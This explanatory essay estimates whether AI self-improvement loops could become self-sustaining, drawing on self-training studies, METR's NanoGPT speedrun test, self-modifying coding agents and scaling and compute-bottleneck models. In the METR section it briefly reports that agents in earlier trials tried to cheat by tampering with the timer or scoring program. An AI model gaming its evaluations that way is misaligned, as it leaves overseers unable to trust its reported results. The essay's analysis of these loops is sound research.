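A language model that trains on its own answers is about the smallest research system to which Burtsev's reproduction number could apply. Experimenters can hold every outside input fixed and run the training loop until it stops. Other experimenters have had AI agents work on the programs that train small models. The agents found real improvements, but in most of these experiments the improvements went into a different model, so they don't count toward k, which includes only gains that return to the agent.

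### Training on a model's own answers

In this form of self-training, a model writes many answers to each question and checks them, and the experimenters retrain it on the ones that pass. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so all of the improvement has to come from the model's own checks.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a check raises accuracy. It compares the accuracy of the answers that pass with the accuracy of all the answers, and calls the difference the generation-verification gap. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct, and the check passes 30 of those and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Half of the answers that pass are correct, so the gap is 10 points. A check that passed correct and wrong answers at the same rate would leave accuracy at 40%, however many answers it rejected. Retraining on the answers that pass then gives the model this gain in accuracy,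 because it learns to produce answers like them. A model can therefore improve in this way only as far as it judges answers better than it produces them.

The team tested models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters and drew 128 answers to each question. On trivia, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen-2 models answered 41% of questions correctly. Keeping only the answers that passed its own check added less than one point, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Checking should help more on small sudoku puzzles, since it is much easier to check a grid than to fill it in. The same model solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the answers that passed its check were correct. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on sudoku, apparently because they could not check a grid any better than they could solve one. The gain from checking therefore depends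 on the model as well as the task.

Training on model-generated data can make a model worse if there is no reliable check. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this decline, and another in which a reliable checker prevented it. Sampling alone can cause some of the decline. A pattern that appears in one answer out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a model retrained only on a sample that lacks it is unlikely to recover it.

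### What the repeated rounds imply for k

To see how long the gains last, the team repeated the loop on school mathematics problems with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model reasoned step by step before it judged an answer correct or incorrect. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in all four models. With a cruder check, in which the 7-billion-parameter model only gave a probability that each answer was correct, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

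The values for each round appear only in a plot, so estimating their ratio takes two assumptions. The first is that the gap starts at about 2.5 points, the gain that the same kind of check achieved with the largest Qwen-2 model. The second is that "almost zero" means half a point, where the plot has a reference line. If the gap falls from 2.5 points to 0.5 in two rounds, each gap is about 0.45 times the one before, and if it takes three rounds, the ratio is about 0.58. The total gain would be between 4.5 and 6 points. So k for this loop is roughly 0.5, well below the threshold, and Millidge's 2022 guess that self-training has diminishing returns looks right for this design.

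The experiments also suggest why the gains stop. In the example with 100 answers, the check passes correct answers 1.5 times as often as wrong ones. If its mistakes were random, accuracy would keep rising with each round of retraining, from 40% to 50%, 60% and 69%. But if it makes the same mistakes every time, it removes nothing more after the first round, because the remaining wrong answers are the ones it has already passed.

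The results look much more like the second case. Over the rounds, the models became more likely to find a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many. They had apparently settled on wrong answers to some questions and lost the rare correct ones. A better check should therefore restore some of the gains, and when Song and colleagues had more capable models check the same model's answers, the gap did grow. The k of 0.5 describes a model that can't detect some of its own mistakes, and we can't infer from it that further improvement is hard to find.

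### How a test or a teacher distorts the ratio

Test accuracy can be a misleading measure of each round's gain, even when experimenters record it perfectly. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose by more than the gap after the first round. Retraining had also taught them to write answers in the format that the marking program expected, a gain that can happen only once. If formatting added 2 points to a true first gain of 2.5, and the second gain was 1.1, the ratio of the second gain to the first would be 0.24 instead of 0.44.

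A ceiling on the score does more harm. A hypothetical model starts with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, or odds of 1 to 1. Each round raises the natural logarithm of those odds, and each rise is 20% larger than the last, so k is 1.2 on that scale.

| Round | Rise in log-odds | Score afterwards | Gain in points | Ratio to previous gain | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
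| 1 | 1.00 | 73.1% | 23.1 | – | 46% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 90.0% | 16.9 | 0.73 | 63% |
| 3 | 1.44 | 97.4% | 7.4 | 0.44 | 74% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 99.5% | 2.1 | 0.28 | 82% |

Measured in points, this process looks subcritical from the second round on, but the last column suggests the opposite. Song and colleagues use a similar correction, which divides each gain by the room left for improvement. This can't settle which scale is right, but it helps show whether gains are shrinking because scores are near the ceiling. The ceiling probably doesn't explain their result, since the gains stalled in the same way on a much harder set of mathematics problems.

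Outside help can instead raise the ratio. Suppose a model's own gains are 4, 2 and 1 points, so that k is 0.5, and a stronger model adds 3 points in every round by marking its answers. The measured gains are then 7, 5 and 4, and the ratios are 0.71 and 0.80. The loop didn't improve the stronger model, but that model's help makes the loop look nearly self-sustaining. A checking program written by a person has the same effect. One could count the checker as part of the research system, as Burtsev would, but the resulting k applies only where an equally good checker exists, and nobody has one for most AI research work.

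### Agents that speed up the training of small models

Programs that train models are a more natural target for AI research than school mathematics, and their speed is easy to measure. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed error as fast as possible. Since May 2024, people have cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

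AI systems have contributed to a few of the records. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe two of these contributions. One replaced slow loops with library calls and saved about 1.2%, and the other merged two operations on the graphics chip and saved about 0.9%. By comparison, Muon, an optimiser that people invented for the contest, saved 21%, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters.

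In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work alone on a similar program for about two days. It tried some 700 changes, each with a training run of about five minutes, and kept around 20. Together, those 20 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%, or roughly 0.6% per change. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he hadn't found them himself, though he did not consider them groundbreaking. A few only changed the random seed, the number that sets a run's starting point, so their gains are more likely to be luck than real improvements.

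METR (2026) ran a more careful test in July. It gave agents based on six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the 78th NanoGPT record, a training run that took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs and up to five days. The agents could edit the training code but not the timer or the scoring program, because agents in earlier trials had tried to cheat. METR then looked for the budget at which people would have done as well as the agents with the same money, which it called the expenditure horizon.

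The raw results overstated progress because an agent keeps its best time so far, which lucky measurements can lower but unlucky ones can't raise. If none of its changes had any effect and the timing noise had a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best of 10 attempts would look about 0.46% faster, the best of 100 about 0.75% and the best of 1,000 about 0.97%. Noise alone therefore produces a smooth curve with diminishing returns. When METR ran each promising version at least 40 more times, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 kept a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

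The contest's maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's were worth keeping. He would have rejected as brittle one Opus 4.8 change that extended training past the planned end until the error reached the target. He liked some of the ideas, especially GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

METR had also tried starting from a much older record, but had to exclude those runs because the models had memorized later records from their training data. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. The gains therefore came from human contributors' work that the models had memorized, much as they came from the stronger marker in the example above.

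### Working METR's figures through the ratio

METR's results can be converted into a series of gains. METR calculated the horizon under three assumptions about how much people must spend to get a 1% speed-up: $1,000, $2,500 and $10,000. At the horizon, the agent and the people achieve the same speed-up, so each horizon gives one point on the agent's curve. If a 1% speed-up costs people $2,500, a horizon of $3,300 means a speed-up of 1.32%.

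| Agent | At the $1,000 assumption | At the $2,500 assumption | At the $10,000 assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.12% after $120 | 1.32% after $3,300 | 1.44% after $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.16% after $160 | 0.92% after $2,300 | 0.94% after $9,400 |

The last figure for Opus 4.8 lies beyond the $10,000 budget, so METR presumably extended a curve that had flattened. If a round costs $3,300, the first round produced a gain of 1.32% and the next two together added about 0.12%. These numbers fit a constant ratio of 0.08 between each round's gain and the previous one's, so the gains appear to nearly stop after the first round.

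But this ratio of 0.08 measures how quickly one unchanging agent runs out of improvements it can find. It isn't k, because Opus 4.8 didn't change during the run and nobody used the faster training program to build a better Opus.

The ratio method also gives the wrong answer for the human contributors' work on NanoGPT. Using interviews with two of them and a language model's estimates for the rest, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. That figure showed no clear trend as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Equal amounts of work brought equal percentage gains, so the ratio was about 1, and the method would have called the process critical. But the process had no feedback, because a faster NanoGPT doesn't make anyone better at speeding up NanoGPT. The gains continued because people kept putting in hours.

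In the Jones model, steady returns like these mean that β is close to zero, so ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of people's hours are rough. Still, the comparison suggests that the agents stalled because of their own limits. Further improvements to the program were possible, and by July the contest's record was better than anything the agents had produced.

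### Why an agent's gains fall off

Cunningham and Shetty explain the stall with a picture of a robot that picks apples. It works fast and cheaply, but it can't reach above a certain height. People are slower and can reach the whole tree. Let h be the share of the apples that the robot can reach, and let H and M be the amounts of human and machine search so far, in units that find about 63% of the apples within the searcher's reach. The share of apples still on the tree is then

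h × e^(−H − M) + (1 − h) × e^(−H)

M appears only in the first term because more machine search picks none of the high apples. If h is 0.3 and no apples have been picked yet, the first unit of machine search takes 19% of all the apples, the second 7% and the third 2.6%. However long the robot works, 70% remain. Each unit of human search takes the same fraction of the apples that are left, which matches the steady human returns in the speedrun.

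In this example, each of the robot's gains is 0.37 times the last. That ratio depends on what counts as a round. If a round were two units of search, the ratio would be 0.14, with no change to the robot or the tree. The 0.08 from METR's figures has the same weakness and would have been higher if the rounds had been smaller.

In this model, two runs of an agent are also worth less than two people, because once the first has picked the low apples, the second finds the same bare branches. It therefore makes sense to pay for agents first and then go back to people. If the robot finds apples ten times as fast per dollar and h is 0.3, the best time to switch is when the robot has taken about 74% of the apples it can reach. Each new generation of AI models then clears the next few branches, which gives a single jump in progress but no lasting increase in speed. The mathematician Terence Tao has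 described a similar pattern in AI work on Paul Erdős's open problems. AI helped to solve about fifty of them, some six hundred remain, and he expects a few more to be solved with the next big advance in the models.

The apple-picking analogy is incomplete, because a human discovery may put new apples within the robot's reach and agents help people pick faster. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge both points, and add that new models arrive so often that the jumps may blur into a smooth curve. METR's July test supports only part of their estimate. In April they put an agent's contribution to such problems at between a week and a month of professional work, whereas a speed-up of 1 to 1.5% corresponds to between 16 and 24 hours. The starting program already contained some improvements by agents, which would have lowered the result. METR also had not tested the newest models. The Decoder's *METR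 introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 among those missing.

Cunningham and Shetty model self-improvement by letting the robot grow taller as it eats the apples. Suppose each extra centimetre of height brings 0.4 new apples within reach, and each apple adds 2 centimetres. Each centimetre of growth then leads to another 0.8 centimetres, so k is 0.8. If the branches just above the robot were twice as full, k would be 1.6. It could also rise and fall as the robot passed full and empty branches. If people had already picked half the apples higher up, the robot would gain only half as much from growing.

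METR's figures allow a crude estimate of this k, with height measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Opus 4.1 found no efficiency gain, and Opus 4.8 found a gain of 1.5%. The gap between them is probably less than the 16 points that separate Opus 4.8 from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it is 10 points, each point added about 0.15% to the efficiency gain. By the economic calibration, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Multiplying the two rates gives a k of about 0.01. For k to reach 1, each point would have to add about 15%.

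That estimate covers one run per model on one tiny program, and it assumes that a saving there would carry over to the training of a large model. A company could spend far more than $10,000 and also have agents work on its data and its chips' software. The estimate also leaves out the help AI gives human researchers, which accounts for the much higher figure of 0.56 in the economic calibration. Still, it suggests that the models METR tested add very little to the loop when they work alone as agents on this kind of problem.

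### Systems that improve the improver

In METR's test and Karpathy's, agents improved a product but not themselves. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that runs on Gemini models, comes closer to improving itself. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it sped up an important piece of code for training Gemini by 23% and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power through better scheduling. Both gains could benefit the next Gemini, and therefore the next AlphaEvolve.

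The benefit is small, however, because the 23% applies only to that piece of code. If the code took up 5% of the training time, the whole training run would become about 1% shorter, which by the same calibration corresponds to 0.065 points on the index. That difference would be too small to detect in the next AlphaEvolve. Gains of this type also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already using a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed.

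Self-training changes the improver, because the retrained model writes and checks the next round of answers. TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026, also changes the improver by training a model further on the problem it is trying to solve. It made a piece of code for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, more than 15% better than the best human version. But what the model learns is specific to that problem, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at research in general.

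The clearest attempts at self-improvement are coding agents that rewrite themselves. They are inspired by the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. No practical system can find such proofs, so the newer agents make a change and test the result. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several. Gödel Agent modifies its own code as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent builds itself new tools during a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of all its past versions, any of which can be the starting point for a new one.

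*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) includes a control that the other experiments lack. In one version, the agent that wrote the changes stayed the same, and only the agents it produced could vary. That version could not keep improving on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems. The full system did better, so at least some of its gains came from agents that had become better at modifying agents. In another version, the researchers removed the archive of earlier agents, so the latest agent always rewrote itself, and it made very little progress. A chain in which each system builds the next, as Good imagined, was therefore not enough here, because the system also needed to be able to go back to earlier versions and try another path.

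Comparing a self-modifying improver with a fixed one is also a way to measure k properly. A fixed improver's gains shrink only because the remaining improvements are harder to find, which is Burtsev's hardening, σ. When the improver can modify itself, the feedback, χa, offsets part of that decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate of progress falls by 20% for each point gained when the improver is fixed and by 8% when it can change. The feedback then offsets 12 of the 20 percentage points, so R is about 0.6. An experimenter could get real numbers by running the two versions side by side with the same budget, as long as the score stayed well below its ceiling.

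One of the successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also changed what the search selects for. An agent that scores well on a test isn't necessarily good at producing better agents, so this system rates each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. That rating is closer to k than a test score is, because it counts the improvements an agent leads to. But the Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives mostly rewrite the code around a language model without changing the model itself. Their gains are limited to what better code can get from the same model, and people have to supply the next model.

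## Whether results from small models carry over to large ones

Until someone builds a much stronger language model, researchers have to extrapolate to estimate what self-modifying agents would gain from it. Millidge's proposal also relies on extrapolation, in this case of k, and it fails if values from small models don't carry over to large ones.

### Why small experiments often carry over

Prediction error falls in a regular pattern as models grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained three families of small language models, and a power law explained at least 98% of the variation in each family's error. According to Cunningham and colleagues, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure of capability, have risen in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. If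 that trend continues, one of the three elasticities in the economic version of k will stay about the same as models grow. The evidence is thinner for models released since 2024.

Developers rely on this regularity when they plan large runs. Repeating a full-size run with different settings is too expensive, so they test the settings on small models and extrapolate. Ai2, a research institute, published its OLMo-2 recipe with a "ladder" of small models that specifies the best settings at each size. Some inventions also remain useful as models grow. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a stable range. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

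The most direct evidence about k comes from the self-training experiments of Song and colleagues, where the gains ran out at a similar rate in all four models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Measurements of the smallest model alone would have predicted the largest model's rate fairly well. But the experiments covered only a tenfold range of model sizes and one kind of problem, and the self-training loop did not include discovering better algorithms.

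### Algorithms that gain value with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that training algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues first changed one part at a time in a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the inventions they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than half.

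The savings also overlapped. When the team reversed four improvements made since 2017, the model needed 1.33 times as much computing power, less than the 3.55 times they expected from multiplying the separate effects. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, whereas multiplying the separate effects gave 21.7. Even with generous allowances for inventions they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at this size.

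They then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, to see whether the gains changed with size. After subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove, they fitted a power law to each design. The exponent was −0.093 for the modern Transformer, −0.089 for the one without the later improvements, and −0.067 for the LSTM.

The first two exponents are almost equal, so the later improvements help small and large Transformers by about the same factor. The LSTM's error falls more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage over it grows with compute. With these exponents, the advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's training compute rises tenfold (10^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 1.9).

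The second invention that depends on scale is the Chinchilla rule, which corrected a mistake made by extrapolating from small models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data, but they had fitted it to models that were too small and left some parameters out of their count. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much computing power the older rule wastes, and the table applies it at several sizes.

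| Training compute (arithmetic operations) | Efficiency gained by switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.01x |
| 10^20 | 1.2x |
| 10^21 | 1.8x |
| 10^22 | 3.4x |
| 10^23 | 7.3x |

At 10^19 operations, the two rules perform almost equally well, and a noisy experiment would show no difference. Someone who tested the new rule only at that scale would have concluded that it was no improvement.

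The team puts a large training run in 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, it estimates gains of 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else, which together make training about 3,360 times more efficient. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. The earlier study's estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, and better data or inventions that the team did not test may explain the difference.

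### How far to trust the result

Gundlach and colleagues argue against extrapolating from small models, but their argument also relies on extrapolating from small models. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho called it heroic to draw conclusions about 10^23 operations from experiments at or below 10^18. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's 25% smaller or larger, while holding fixed the error measured at 10^16 operations, their estimate of the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also acknowledge that better settings might have improved the larger LSTMs.

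The figures have changed between versions of the paper. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises an earlier version, in which the same two changes accounted for 91% of the gains at 2 × 10^23 operations. The main conclusion did not change, and it may be too weak. The paper counts mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with scale. The gain was sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one study and twentyfold at 10^20 in the other.

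A separate experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), also found slow progress in small models. It combined public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. It measured success on ten fairly easy question sets instead of prediction error. Recipes and data together made training 1.57 times more efficient each year, about half the threefold rate that the economic calibration assumed. Over that period, better data contributed a twelvefold gain and better recipes only a 3.7-fold gain.

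An improvement can also help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and benefits a great deal from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that similarly found that filtering data helps at small scale, but that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. Self-training is also a form of filtering. If its benefit shrinks in the same way, which nobody has shown, k could be lower in large models.

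### The effect on k

Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach's team as finding that efficiency grows about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest current models. The table illustrates how that difference affects k. It keeps the other values from the economic calibration, with research effort tripling every year and a fourfold productivity gain over 16 index points.

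| Where efficiency is measured | Growth per year | Return to research (r) | Threshold per index point | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 1.5x | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| Frontier models | 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |

Both values of k are below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining improvement. But if each index point made research 20% more productive instead of about 9%, k would be 0.48 with the small-model figure and 1.08 with the frontier figure, so only the frontier figure would suggest a self-sustaining process.

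The current version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gives somewhat different rates. Growth at the frontier is 2.1-fold a year, which makes r about 0.68. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over eleven years could be as little as twentyfold, or 1.3-fold a year, which would make r about 0.25.

The frontier figure has a drawback of its own, because it counts gains from buying chips as gains from research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, gives an example. Suppose Transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at 2018 scale and by ten times that factor at 2025 scale. If developers had changed nothing in those seven years except the size of their Transformers, the usual method would still have shown a tenfold improvement in algorithms, or 39% a year. With research effort tripling every year, r would come out at 0.30 even though the research had achieved nothing.

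The answer also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, which gives an r of 0.44 under the same assumption about effort. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so with that comparison efficiency doesn't grow and r is zero.

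The relevant quantity for self-sustaining acceleration is progress at frontier scale with fixed computing power, which neither row of the table measures. Forethought calculated a fixed-compute figure from the earlier version of the paper. With growing compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from switching to the Transformer, which a company that already uses Transformers cannot repeat.

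### Better algorithms that have to wait for chips

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how computing power could limit the feedback loop. With A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute, capability is

min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 20, capability doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. It keeps rising until A reaches 100, when capability is 10,000. After that, better algorithms achieve nothing, and even at A = 1,000 capability is still 10,000. If the developer then doubles T to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000, because the larger training run can use more of what the algorithms offer.

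In this model, k can be well above 1 until A catches up with T, and then drop to zero. A small model reaches that ceiling early, so an experimenter could measure a k of zero in a system that would be supercritical with more chips. The ceiling would not be visible in the historical record either, because the usual way to calculate algorithmic quality is to divide capability by training compute. Above the ceiling, the result is T, so algorithms seem to improve exactly as fast as the company buys chips.

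Nobody has fitted this formula to data, and Cunningham and colleagues offer a different explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up. They needed large training runs to test those methods, and they had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a small run. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might look for these neglected methods and find them.

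The NanoGPT speedrun gives this explanation some support. Its contestants have cut the training time of one small model nearly fivefold a year, compared with 1.5-fold a year for small models in general. But part of the gain can happen only once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that tuning a program to its hardware might make a careless first version about 20 times faster. One speedrun gain of 9% came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the program uses.

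Forethought also warns that past returns to research may overstate or understate future ones. If large training runs make new kinds of algorithms possible, AI researchers working with 10^32 operations might find many improvements that nobody can find at 10^27. A low return today would then be weak evidence of what the return will be after several more years of scaling.

### Abilities that small models lack

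A loop may also depend on an ability that small models don't have, such as checking sudoku grids in the experiments of Song and colleagues. Ho points out that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers, would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2 but became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. An experimenter with only small models would have measured a loop without reasoning training, and even an accurate result could have been useless for predicting the loop that developers later built.

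Researchers disagree about whether such abilities really appear suddenly. On many tests, small models score almost nothing and larger ones then improve sharply. Sceptics reply that the jump often comes from the way the test counts success. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model must get all of them right. As its accuracy on a single step rises steadily, its success on the whole task changes abruptly:

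| Accuracy per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Researchers who record only completed tasks would see almost no progress as accuracy on each step rises from 70% to 80%, and then a jump. They could have predicted the jump by recording accuracy on each step, provided that errors on different steps are independent.

This helps forecasters but doesn't make k constant. If a research project is useful only when all of its many steps work, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time adds almost nothing to the self-improvement loop, while one that succeeds 99% of the time adds a great deal. The jump in k is then real, even though the underlying skill improved smoothly. Experimenters should therefore measure models on the skills a research task requires, record how often they complete the whole task, and use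 the skill measurements to predict the completion rate.

Lourie, Hu and Cho found that such predictions often fail in practice. Which of two methods works better can also depend on model size. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than models trained on OpenWebText, an older and much smaller set of web pages. Patel and Han expect larger models to do better with the Pile, because OpenWebText has too little text for them.

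### Reinforcement learning

Public evidence is scarcest for reinforcement learning, although this method resembles a self-improvement loop more closely than ordinary training does. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker rewards the correct answers, and training makes similar answers more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has a 0.6% chance of producing at least one correct answer, while a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance.

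Forethought reports that, in several studies, small models stopped improving under reinforcement learning at a far lower level than large ones. It thinks the method probably depends strongly on scale but does not consider the evidence conclusive. Ho cites work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. Such an improvement helps more in a long training run than in a short one, so a brief experiment would underestimate it.

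Companies have run much larger experiments, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, most scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain unpublished. Outsiders would find them difficult to work out because reinforcement learning is the last stage of training, and its results depend on choices made in every earlier stage. Forethought adds that reinforcement learning's main value probably lies in helping models with unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure. A curve fitted to scores on familiar problems could fail to capture that benefit, even if the curve is smooth.

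### Testing the extrapolation

A gain that changes with scale may still be predictable if researchers measure it at several model sizes and extend the curve. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that researchers already do this successfully, since algorithmic progress has not slowed even though very few training runs reach frontier size. Josephson suspects that the experiments leading companies call small would not be considered small elsewhere, because they may use hundreds of the most powerful chips. If he is right, a k measured in a model with 100 million parameters may be useless for predicting the frontier, while one measured in a mid-sized model may be quite informative.

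Researchers could test whether results carry over by running the same self-improvement loop on models of at least four sizes, such as 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. They would use the results from the smaller models to predict the result for the largest, and publish that prediction before running the largest model. The models should share a design and training data. Each would need a control run in which the improver stays fixed, and problems hard enough to keep its scores well below the maximum.

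Suppose the three smaller models gave k values of 0.40, 0.46 and 0.52. Extending the straight line through them gives 0.58 for the fourth. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the difference between the predicted and measured values for the fourth model has a standard error of about 0.09, so any result from 0.40 to 0.76 would be compatible with the line. A result of 0.95 would be strong evidence of a threshold between the third and fourth sizes, while 0.65 would be very little evidence for or against one. Running every experiment four times would halve the standard error, so the test could detect a much smaller jump in k.

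Each success would support extrapolating that loop by one more factor of ten, but not extrapolating to a loop that only larger models can complete. To study such a loop, researchers would have to start with models that can already complete it, however badly, and even the smallest of these may be large and dangerous.

Other experiments could test the individual links. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would show whether the gap between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold growth is real. Gundlach and colleagues completed their final runs in three days on eight V100 chips, so a well-funded laboratory could repeat them with far more computing power. Patel and Han propose a larger version of their own experiment to find out whether data or recipes depend more on scale. To test whether researchers have simply neglected small training runs, a company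 could give equally skilled teams the same research budget but different fixed limits on training compute. If the teams with the lowest limits improved efficiency as fast as the others, the slow progress in small models would reflect past priorities and would not show what a self-improving system could achieve on fixed hardware.

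## Whether computing power and other limits hold k below 1

Most of the small self-improvement experiments needed little computing power. Karpathy's agent could test a change to its tiny model in five minutes, so it could try nearly everything it thought of. Frontier laboratories can't do that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 tests a week and its staff have 100 ideas worth testing. If better AI doubles the number of ideas, half of them go untested, and the extra ideas help only if someone can pick out the better half before testing.

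A k measured where tests are easy to run may therefore be too high for a company where they are scarce. In the economic version of k, the shortage affects u, the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. A measurement of u at a company already includes the effect of today's shortage. But if AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips, u could fall, which would lower k.

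### Labour and computing power in one formula

Economists describe such shortages with a CES formula, which stands for constant elasticity of substitution. It combines two inputs by raising each to the same power, taking a weighted average and then undoing the power. With L for research labour (human and artificial), Q for experimental compute and E for research effort, all relative to today's level, it reads

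E = [αQ^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α is the importance of computing power today, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Q^α × L^(1 − α), in which more labour always helps, though less than proportionally. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of one limits output however much the other increases.

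With both weights at one half, Q at 1 and ρ at −0.2, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows, which leaves (1/2)^(−5) = 32. Unlimited AI labour would therefore speed up research by at most about 30 times. The table shows how quickly research approaches this limit.

| Research labour, relative to today | Speed at ρ = 0 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
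| 100x | 10x | 6.0x | 3.9x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 10x | 4.9x |
| 1,000,000x | 1,000x | 24x | 5.6x |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32x | 5.7x |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times. One study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. Progress could still slow after reaching the limit, because ideas become harder to find.

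The formula also shows how k changes as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort today, but only 0.2% once labour has grown a thousandfold without new chips. If AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, k is r, the return to research, multiplied by that figure (0.5 today). Suppose r is 2.5. An experimenter with so much computing power that only labour matters would measure a k of 2.5. At a laboratory with today's balance of labour and computing power, k would be 1.25. It would fall to 1 when labour had grown about 7.6-fold without new chips, and to 0.5 after a thousandfold increase.

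### What four companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace labour at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became far cheaper relative to wages. If it can easily replace labour, the companies should have bought much more of it per employee.

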